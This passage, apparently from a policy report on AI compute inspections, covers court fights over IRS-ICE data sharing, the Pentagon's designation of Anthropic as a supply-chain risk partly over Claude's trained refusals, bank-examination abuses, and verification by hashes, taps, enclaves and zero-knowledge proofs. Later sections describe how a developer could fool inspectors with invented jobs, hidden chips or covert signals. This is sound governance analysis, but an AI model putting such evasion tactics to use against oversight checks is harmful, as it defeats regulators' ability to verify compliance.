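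One exception lets the IRS give certain information to other federal agencies for non-tax criminal investigations. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address in writing. Recipients must be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or a related proceeding, and may use the information only for that purpose.

In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information in this way with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE* reports that the deal led the acting IRS commissioner to resign. ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS compared the names and taxpayer numbers in ICE's file with its own records and released the address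 when they matched.

For these matches, the IRS did not compare the address ICE supplied with its own. It only required the address field to contain a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a zip code. Some entries read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street. The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, nearly 4 percent of those ICE requested, and matched about 90 percent of them by taxpayer number. It later estimated that ICE's address information was potentially incomplete or insufficient in fewer than 5 percent of the 47,289 cases, which would be at most about 2,360 people.

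All these addresses went to a single ICE employee. The government argued that an officer could be personally and directly engaged in an investigation that began with a high-level view of agency data, but the district court in Washington disagreed. In November 2025 it held that the law excluded people who merely relayed taxpayer information, and ordered the IRS to stop sharing it except in strict compliance with section 6103.

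The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, has since ruled separately on the written agreement between the agencies and on the procedure the IRS actually used. In February 2026 it refused to block the agreement. It found that section 6103 allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request, and declined to read in a ban on large-scale requests that was not in the text. On 8 September it upheld the order against the procedure. It held that the procedure was probably unlawful because it did not require ICE to supply a taxpayer's address and did not limit the information to people working directly on the case.

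The February ruling shows how definitions can weaken a firewall. The law protects a taxpayer's identity, including his address, less than other information from his return, so the government could seek addresses alone. A compute law that protected "trade secrets" but treated a developer's chip count or data-center address as basic identifying information would create a similar loophole.

The government challenged the order, arguing that the organizations suing it had not shown an injury that would entitle them to go to court, and that the procedure was not the kind of final decision that judges can review, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*. It also complained that the order hindered criminal investigations. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges called this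 "a gripe with Congress, not the court". They warned that officials who willfully and illegally disclose tax information face severe civil and criminal consequences.

An order against the IRS could prevent further transfers, but ICE already had the addresses. A federal court in Massachusetts therefore ordered ICE and its parent department in February 2026 not to view, copy or use them. The government appealed. At a hearing on 7 October, the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's private returns (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

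The strict wording of section 6103 worked well because it gave judges specific conditions to enforce. The IRS's internal checks failed, even though the agency had signed an agreement that repeated the law's requirements. Outside groups challenged the sharing, but the public learned of the incomplete addresses only in February 2026, about half a year after the transfer, when the IRS's chief risk officer described them in a court filing. Eight senators demanded details the next day, and House members asked the Treasury's tax inspector general to investigate. When a House committee questioned the head of the IRS in March, he generally declined to comment because of the lawsuits.

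The district court's order also requires the IRS to give notice before it shares more information. The notice may be under seal so that a suspect does not learn of the investigation. The appeals court defended this requirement, reasoning that an unlawful disclosure would probably be difficult or impossible to remedy. A law on compute inspections could require the same notice from the start, to the developer or, if secrecy is necessary, to an outside monitor. A monitor who saw that one employee would receive 47,000 records would have had good reason to stop the transfer and ask what investigation he was working on.

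## Can an inspection be used to punish a disfavored company?

Officials could use a compute inspection to punish a company without clearly breaking any rule. The inspecting agency usually decides whom to examine, how much to ask for and how long to take, and each decision can cost a company money before anyone has found wrongdoing. No public case seems to involve a compute inspection, so the evidence comes from related uses of official power. In 2026 the Pentagon declared the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One federal court found this was illegal retaliation, while another upheld a parallel order. American bank regulators have also used confidential examinations to discourage lawful business.

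### Where officials have a choice

An inspection involves at least six decisions, and the law often allows a wide range of answers to each.

| Decision | A harsh choice | A lenient choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to inspect | The same critic every year | Never the national favorite |
| How much to demand | Complete job logs and interviews with senior researchers | A one-page worksheet |
| How long to take | The file stays open for a year | The file closes in a week |
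| How to word the findings | "Underreported its compute" | "Within the permitted error" |
| What to publish | The company's name and every criticism | Nothing |
| What sanction to impose | The largest fine, or a ban on sales | A private reminder |

Biased selection is hard to prove. Suppose ten developers exceed the threshold and the agency draws two names at random each year. The chance that it draws one particular developer three years in a row is 0.2^3, or 0.8 percent. But the chance that this happens to at least one of the ten is about 8 percent, so it would not be very surprising. It would be much more suspicious if the developer had publicly attacked the government just before the first draw. Most agencies would also have good reasons not to draw at random, since they want to look hardest at the largest or riskiest models, but an agency with a grudge could give the same reasons.

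Delay can hurt a company as much as a fine. Suppose a developer must wait for a review to end before it releases a model that it expects to earn €5 million a day. A 60-day delay would cost it up to €300 million, though some of those sales may only be postponed. That equals the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The Commission has to justify a fine in a decision that the company can challenge in court, but an agency that is still reviewing the file may not yet have made a decision to challenge.

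Inspectors can word a report to make a company look better or worse, even when everyone agrees on the numbers. Suppose a developer estimates 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP and the inspectors arrive at 1.05 × 10^25. Their figure is about 7 percent higher, well within the 30 percent error that the EU allows. The report could state that the developer's estimate was acceptable, or that the developer did not declare a model above the 10^25 threshold. Both statements are accurate, but a customer who reads only the second will probably think the company cheated.

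Any of these steps can be lawful on its own and still be punitive, because what makes it a punishment is the reason behind it. A judge who looks at a single request for job logs will ask whether the agency had the power to make it, and the answer will often be yes. Retaliation means official action taken against a company because of what it lawfully said or did. To see it, someone has to know why the officials acted and how they treated similar companies, and neither fact is likely to be in the inspected company's file. (American courts have a test for retaliation, which turns largely on motive.)

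An agency can punish one company by being lenient toward the others. If most developers make some mistake in their compute records, the agency can enforce the rules against one of them and forgive the rest. It could then truthfully tell a court that the punished company broke the rules. Favoritism is harder to notice than harassment, because the company that escaped inspection will not complain and its rivals may never learn that it escaped. It may also be worse for the public, because a dangerous model may go unchecked when inspectors skip a favored developer, whereas harassment wastes a developer's time and money.

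### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company did not think Claude was safe enough for either use. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

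On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.

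The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government issued the formal designation within a week, under two laws on the security of government computer systems. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* describes Anthropic as the only American company to have received it, as of September 2026.

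Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He also claimed that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. These are understandable worries for a military buyer, but Michael also cited as a reason that the company had engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He is now building the Super Intelligence Force's system for breach reports.

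Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures for the duration of the case. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude whenever it liked, but objected to the other measures, which she wrote "appear designed to punish Anthropic". The government's lawyers did not defend the most sweeping measure as Hegseth had announced it, and agreed at the hearing that a defense contractor would not lose its contract for using Claude in unrelated work.

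Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing beforehand, and gone beyond the law it relied on. Several pieces of evidence persuaded her that the security rationale was a pretext:

- **Order of events.** Michael's memorandum is dated one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Nothing in the government's records from before the dispute identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.
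- **Continued negotiations.** The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.
- **Changing reasons.** In March Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it could not reach a model already running on Pentagon systems, and the government's argument shifted to the risk of a sabotaged update.
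- **No milder option.** The law required officials to consider less intrusive measures, but the record did not show that they had looked at any.

The court declared the measures unlawful, cancelled the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and permanently barred the agencies from carrying them out, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. It refused to delay the order by seven days. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of agencies that had taken no relevant action. The government can still buy AI from other companies.

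The Justice Department had argued that the designation came from a disagreement over a contract and had nothing to do with Anthropic's opinions. The government indicated it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Its earlier appeal against the March injunction was still pending in October.

### A second court disagrees

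Anthropic had to challenge the other designation in a different court, the D.C. Circuit, because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act sends such cases directly there. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

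On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He also found the procedure fair, because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and let the company contest it.

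The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which partly explains the disagreement. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for foreign saboteurs, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

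But the courts disagreed about free speech for reasons that the definitions do not explain. Lin relied on the passages about the press in Michael's memorandum, while the D.C. Circuit emphasized the refused contract term. They also read some of the same events differently. Lin noted that one case of Claude refusing requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. She also noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation.

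Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing insofar as it explains why the government went so much further than changing suppliers. The D.C. Circuit's account explains the timing reasonably well, since the measures came right after Anthropic refused the contract term. Officials may have had both reasons. The courts have not settled the matter, so it would be wrong to call the episode either proven retaliation or an ordinary contract dispute.

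On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the second designation remains in force, and defense contractors must comply with it.

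### What carries over to an inspection

The Pentagon's action was a procurement measure. No inspector visited Anthropic's data centers or asked for a FLOP figure. A customer needs much less justification than a regulator, and even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude without justifying the decision to a judge. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a wartime decision about military systems, and courts tend to defer to the government on those. A civilian agency that fined a developer over its compute estimate would probably get less deference. So the case does not show that American regulators punish developers through inspections, or that courts would let them.

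The Anthropic case shows how quickly an official label can do damage. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. By Anthropic's own estimate, which the government did not rebut, the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin's first injunction came 27 days after the announcements, which is fast for a court, but nervous customers may not wait that long. A public finding that a developer "concealed compute" could have a similar effect, even if the agency later withdrew it.

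Anthropic won under one statute and is still excluded under another. A developer could face the same difficulty if an inspection agency, an export-control office and a procurement department could each act on the same finding. Even if it persuaded one judge that the finding was unfair, it might still have to challenge the other two bodies' actions in separate cases.

An inspection could also give hostile officials a larger record than the Pentagon had. Lin called the government's record "slim" and relied heavily on its weakness. An agency that had spent six months in a developer's job logs would have thousands of pages, and in any project of that size some of them will contain errors. Officials who had already decided to punish the company could cite the worst ones as their reason, and a judge would find it much harder to call the decision baseless.

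Inspections also leave evidence that can protect a company. Before the dispute, Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Lin cited this as a sign that the Pentagon had not previously distrusted it. A developer with several years of clean compute inspections could cite that record in the same way if officials reported a problem the week after it criticized a minister. This only works if the developer receives a dated, written result from each inspection and is allowed to show it to others.

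### Political control over the testing unit

If Congress ordered compute inspections, CAISI would be an obvious candidate to carry them out because it already has working relationships with the main developers. Its treatment in 2026 gives some idea of how independent such an inspectorate would be.

In April a former Anthropic researcher became CAISSI's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Another possible explanation is concern about a conflict of interest, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, but his work history was already known when he was chosen. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute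 has since also been its acting director.

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the unit to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The White House had also made the unit remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The unit continued to test models internally. A White House spokeswoman described the administration's AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contribute. There are good reasons to coordinate, since developers would not know which verdict to follow if the NSA and a Commerce Department unit published conflicting ones on the same model, and a careless report on a model's hacking abilities could help criminals.

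The same events also look like a struggle for influence. Some administration officials resented Cairncross's growing role and thought the order gave a new group work that the unit was already doing. OpenAI had urged the government to strengthen the unit. These facts make it less likely that the halt was aimed at a particular developer, but it affects developers in much the same way as if it had been. They can no longer point to a published report of a good test result, and officials who know about a bad one can mention it privately.

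According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials said that by the autumn, officials at CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the unit. Critics told the Associated Press that politics might start to influence decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the government might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the unit more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

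Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result or told CAISSI to pursue a company. The arrangement still matters because an informal reporting line could leave no record of an order to inspect a certain developer beyond someone's memory of a phone call, whereas a formal line would usually put the order in writing. The small budget adds to the problem. A unit that can afford few inspections has to choose its targets, and whoever influences that choice helps decide which companies face the burden of an inspection.

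The leaders of an independent inspectorate could hold grudges too, and voters could not easily remove them. Ministers also have a legitimate role in setting priorities, such as asking inspectors to concentrate on the largest training runs. A reasonable rule would let ministers publish general instructions but not privately name companies for inspection.

### What bank examinations show

Bank supervision is probably the closest parallel to a long-running inspection program. Examiners visit banks regularly, read confidential records, and can cause problems for a bank without formally penalizing it. Banks generally may not publish what examiners tell them. Two disputes involving the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many American banks, show what this can lead to and how long the evidence takes to appear.

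In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment companies that handled money for fraudulent merchants. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, complained that the government's real aim was to cut lawful but unpopular businesses off from banking. A list the FDIC had published in 2011 made the complaint more plausible. It covered merchants associated with high-risk activity, and included ammunition sellers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014.

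Internal emails that a House committee published later that year showed that some FDIC officials were strongly hostile to payday lending. The FDIC's inspector general reported in 2015 that the agency had played only a small part in Choke Point itself, and found no evidence that it had used the list to target banks. But some bank executives had understood the list as a warning to drop those customers. In 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders and acknowledged that certain employees had acted inconsistently with its policies. The documents therefore showed that some officials had applied improper pressure, but not that the FDIC had coordinated a campaign against every business on the list, as critics had charged.

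Clearer evidence comes from a related case involving refund anticipation loans, which some banks offered to let customers borrow against an expected tax refund. In 2016 the FDIC's inspector general found that senior officials at the agency had wanted banks to leave this lawful business and had used aggressive supervision to get them out, without issuing formal guidance that banks could read and challenge. The officials may have been right that the loans were a bad deal for customers, but they could have proposed a rule and defended it in public. Instead, they settled a question of policy with powers meant for checking whether banks were safe.

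The second dispute concerned cryptocurrency. Between March 2022 and May 2023 the FDIC wrote to banks that offered or planned crypto services and asked them to pause or not expand. The inspector general found in October 2023 that the agency had set no expected timeframe for reviewing the information banks sent. So a bank could answer every question and still not know when or whether the pause would end.

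The letters became public only after a research firm hired by Coinbase, a crypto exchange, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDIC released 25 of them, addressed to 24 banks, and published many more documents in February 2025. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said that banks had faced repeated requests for information and months of silence from the agency. Hill had long criticized the earlier policy, so his summary deserves some caution, but the letters themselves clearly ask banks to pause.

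The FDIC's letters to banks are weaker evidence for the claim that regulators secretly ordered banks to close crypto companies' accounts, because they mostly concern services that the banks themselves wanted to offer. The FDIC also had real risks to consider, as the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 showed. A cautious regulator might well have slowed these projects down, but in fairness it should have told each bank what it needed to show and by what date.

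Developers can expect similar difficulties if compute inspections are as secret as bank examinations. Confidentiality protects a developer's trade secrets, but if the developer must also stay silent, rivals, journalists and legislators who might notice unequal treatment can't see how the agency behaved. The crypto companies that suspected pressure had to sue for letters that their banks already held. An inspection law could avoid this by requiring only officials and their experts to keep inspections secret. The developer could then publish the requests it received, the dates and the result, with its own technical details removed.

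## How little can an inspector see and still check the claim?

An official who asks whether a training run crossed a legal threshold needs only a yes or a no. In principle, a machine that both sides trust could examine the records and display only that answer, so the official wouldn't have to read the training code or take away any logs. Weapons inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. For AI, researchers have designed most of the parts and tested some of them, but nobody appears to have used them together on a large training run. The checks that are ready today require inspectors to see more than the answer.

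### Starting from the question

Data minimization means collecting and keeping only what officials need to answer an inspection's question, so they have to choose that question first. The question "How did this company train its model?" could justify a request for almost any document, but a much narrower one, such as "Did this run use more than 10^25 FLOP?", can sometimes be answered with a few numbers.

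Suppose a developer has 2,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and has been training for 30 days. The most it could have computed is:

2,000 × 10^15 × (30 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about half the European threshold, so the answer is no. The inspector needs the number and type of chips and the start date, plus some assurance that the developer has no other chips. He doesn't need job logs or the chips' real efficiency. (Many chips work faster with less precise numbers, so he should use the highest speed the chip offers.)

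An inspector also has little to check when a developer admits it crossed the threshold, since the developer has already accepted the extra duties. The hard cases are developers that had enough chips to cross the threshold but claim they did not.

Even these developers need not explain everything. In the earlier example, 50,000 chips running for 90 days provide 108 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer can show how it used 106 million of them. The remaining 2 million could have produced at most 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, even at top speed, which is too little for a complete run above the European threshold. The inspector can leave them unexplained, and the developer can keep its abandoned experiments private. The inspector would need to ask more only if a declared model was already so close to the threshold that some of the unexplained computation could have pushed it over.

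The threshold in the question must also stay fixed, because an official who could vary it would soon narrow down the exact figure.

### What weapons inspectors agree not to see

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets one member country request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a site in another. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, so the negotiators added managed access, which means agreed limits on what inspectors see. The inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products, so that inspectors don't learn what else the factory makes.

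In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered has nothing to do with the suspected violation. Otherwise, a country could hide a weapon under the same sheet as a trade secret. Countries have practiced this kind of managed access in exercises but have not tested it in a real dispute, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

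Data center staff could cover whiteboards and screens, keep the inspector on an agreed route, and let him choose five of 50 halls for a chip count. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have accepted constant escorts for decades. Covering things up works best when the inspector can recognize a violation by looking, but a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing, so he also needs a way to test records without reading them.

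Nuclear scientists faced a similar problem with warheads. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the detailed measurement would reveal design secrets. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows only the result, with a green light for a pass. It checked, among other things, whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade, and whether there was more than an agreed mass.

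The inspector has to trust that the device doesn't always show green, and the host has to trust that it doesn't secretly store the measurement. Britain and Norway, which began building a prototype together in 2007, kept the electronics simple so that both sides could examine them. They also planned to make several identical copies so that the inspector could choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The host would keep any device that had measured a warhead.

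A machine that checks a training run would need to be far more complicated than a radiation detector with two lights. Engineers have not found an accepted way to prove that a complex electronic system has no hidden functions, and this is probably the hardest part of the nuclear work to carry over to AI.

### A compute check, step by step

The developer commits to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will test. During training, it regularly saves the state of the model and lists the data used since the last save. It runs each record through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, and there is no practical way to construct a second file that gives the same string. The developer sends the inspector only these strings, called hash commitments.

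A hash can still reveal the contents of a very short record. If a file contained only a chip count, an inspector could hash every number up to a million within seconds and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it.

A long run would produce many hashes, but the developer does not have to file each one separately. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking deep-learning research, combines the hashes from each pass through the data into a single hash, and the researcher can later prove that any particular record was included. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes committing to every training step with compact fingerprints, because full records would be far too long.

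Hashes show that a developer has not changed its account, but the account may have been false from the start. Network taps provide a partly independent record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable between a data center and the outside world. The taps send the inspector hashes of the traffic, and the developer stores the traffic itself. A splitter in the optical fiber gives the developer a copy of whatever the inspector receives, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else. The equipment also rewrites parts of each message's header and changes the message's timing, because a developer might otherwise hide a signal in either.

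Cankaya and colleagues designed this mainly for data centers that answer users' requests. Their taps do not capture traffic between chips inside the building, so they would not directly detect a hidden training run, though they would make it harder to move the resulting model out unnoticed. Taps closer to the chips would capture the training traffic, but Baker and colleagues calculate that each would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to record random samples or process the data as it arrived.

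Once the developer has filed its hashes, someone can choose which records to test. *SciCheck* chooses them using a random value that does not exist until the researcher's commitments are filed, so the researcher cannot prepare only the records that will be tested.

The developer then takes the chosen records to a small, isolated cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side provide and operate the computers, so that it can trust the answer, while the developer controls the room. The developer's guards make sure nobody leaves with a storage device, the screens show only what they should, and no cable or radio signal carries data out. Blocking radio signals may require a metal enclosure around the room.

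The cluster reruns the chosen training segments, each from one saved state to the next, and compares the results with the developer's records. The checking program can also count the operations in each step, multiply that count by the number of steps in the run, and compare the total with the threshold.

The time these checks take depends heavily on the length of a segment. In the earlier example, a model with 860 billion parameters is trained for 7.8 million steps at one step per second on 50,000 chips. If each segment has 10 steps, a cluster of 500 similar chips could repeat 60 segments in about 17 hours. With 1,000 steps per segment, it would need about 70 days.

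But shorter segments require more saved states. Each saved state of this model would take up roughly 12 terabytes, because training software keeps several extra numbers for each parameter. For 10-step segments, the developer would need about 780,000 saved states, or more than 9 million terabytes. It could save every hundredth state and recreate the others on request, but their hashes would match only if its chips gave exactly the same results the second time.

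When the cluster finishes, it releases a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues discuss letting human auditors see some intermediate results and design new tests as they go, which would catch more tricks but reveal more secrets. AI systems might do the auditors' job in future, and the developer could insist on wiping their memories afterwards.

Finally, both sides watch the operators wipe the cluster. One way to prove the wipe is to fill all of the cluster's memory and disks with random numbers, then ask for some of them back. A disk full of new numbers has no room for the old data. The agency does not need to keep its own copy of the records in case of an appeal, because the developer keeps the originals and a court can use the hashes to confirm that they are the same ones.

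### How many records to check

Suppose that 5 percent of a developer's records are false and that the inspector tests 60 at random. The sum works like the earlier one for leaks. Each record has a 95 percent chance of being true, so the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954, or about 95 percent

If only 1 percent of the records are false, the same 60 samples will include a false record with probability 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 percent. The inspector would need about 300 samples to get back to 95 percent.

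| Share of records that are false | 60 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, the inspector can set his sample size by dividing 3 by the smallest share of false records he wants to detect. Detecting a 1% share, for example, takes a sample of 300. The total number of records hardly matters, so that sample works about as well for ten million records as for ten thousand. This helps with data minimization, because the inspector can leave nearly all of a large company's records alone.

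The size of the site still matters, because the same hidden run is a smaller share of the work at a larger site. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take up about 6.4 percent of the work in the 50,000-chip example. If the records cover equal amounts of computing, 60 samples would find part of it about 98 percent of the time. At a site ten times larger, the run would be only 0.64 percent of the work, and 60 samples would find part of it about 32 percent of the time. Officials should therefore set the sample size for each site, based on its size and the smallest violation they care about.

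The calculation also assumes that the test always recognizes a false record. If it does so only 80 percent of the time, checking 60 samples still catches a developer that falsifies 5 percent of its records about 91 percent of the time. The chance of detection would be much lower if the developer knew of a kind of false record that the test always missed, and checking more samples would not raise it.

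### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could do the same job as the isolated cluster. It is a protected part of a chip where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing or changing its data. The inspector and developer agree on a checking program, and the developer encrypts its records so that only that program can open them. The chip then signs the result with a secret key, which shows the inspector that the agreed program produced it.

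*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check for customers who pay a company to fine-tune or run a model. The customers repeat selected blocks of work inside an enclave and compare the results with the company's records. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could also report simpler information, such as trustworthy measurements of a job's size or its hours of operation, which would be nearly everything needed for a threshold check.

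The UK's AI Security Institute has already used enclaves in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, according to Baker and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant example because the enclave is on the AI chip itself, but classes the method as needing research and development before regulators could rely on it.

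The main weakness of enclaves and similar security features is that people keep breaking into them. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so a regulator that relied entirely on one enclave design would be taking a large risk.

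### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data or using special hardware. The developer's software turns a computation into a very large set of equations, commits to all the numbers in them, and produces a short proof that the equations hold. The inspector's software tests the proof at points the developer could not predict, where a false answer would almost certainly fail. The method works for any computation, but producing the proof takes far longer than the original computation.

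The best recent results are for finished models. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model before an auditor picks test text, then proves how well the model scores on it. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These figures cover the model's main operations, which Liang and colleagues benchmarked separately. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed about 13 minutes for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

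A 13-billion-parameter model is about one sixty-sixth the size of the 860-billion-parameter example. More importantly, these systems prove what a model does, but the legal question is how much compute went into making it. Two models with the same score may have taken very different amounts of compute to make.

Proving the training itself is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite a system, Kaizen, that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, a fairly small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 7.8 million steps in sequence would take more than 200 years, and each step for a large language model would be far larger. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cuts the time to about 17 seconds per step by covering only a light form of fine-tuning, which changes a small set of added parameters. Proving ten thousand such steps would take about two days. The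 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of how a developer made a model, including the computation used, as a longer-term goal.

Researchers can reduce the computation needed for verification if they accept some disclosure. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the inspector follows a random path backwards through the network and checks each value along it, which reveals a few of the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the weights hidden and proves each layer separately, so many machines can work at once.

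A much more modest use looks practical now. A developer could commit to the chip-hours of each job and prove that they add up to less than the threshold, without revealing the individual figures. Ordinary cryptographic tools make this easy. The proof would not show that the figures were true, but the inspector could test that by sampling a few jobs.

### What these methods can miss

Sampling a developer's records cannot reveal chips that it never declared, because those chips do not appear in them. Cankaya and colleagues do not cover hidden hardware in their design. Baker and colleagues would look for it by tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. A government checking its own companies can rely on sales and electricity records instead.

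A dishonest developer could also hide a run on declared chips by inventing other work to fill the time. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or submit a program containing useless calculations that it never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-duplicate jobs and unnecessary code. They warn that their defenses against false records rely on rules of thumb and limited experiments, so a new trick may get past them.

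A tap or sensor could contain a hidden transmitter that leaks the developer's data, or a flaw that helps the developer cheat. The splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' design partly addresses this by letting the developer see everything that leaves the tap, whoever built it. The design also avoids any processor that both sides must trust. The isolated cluster still has to run complicated software on sensitive data, and the locked room is probably the developer's best protection there.

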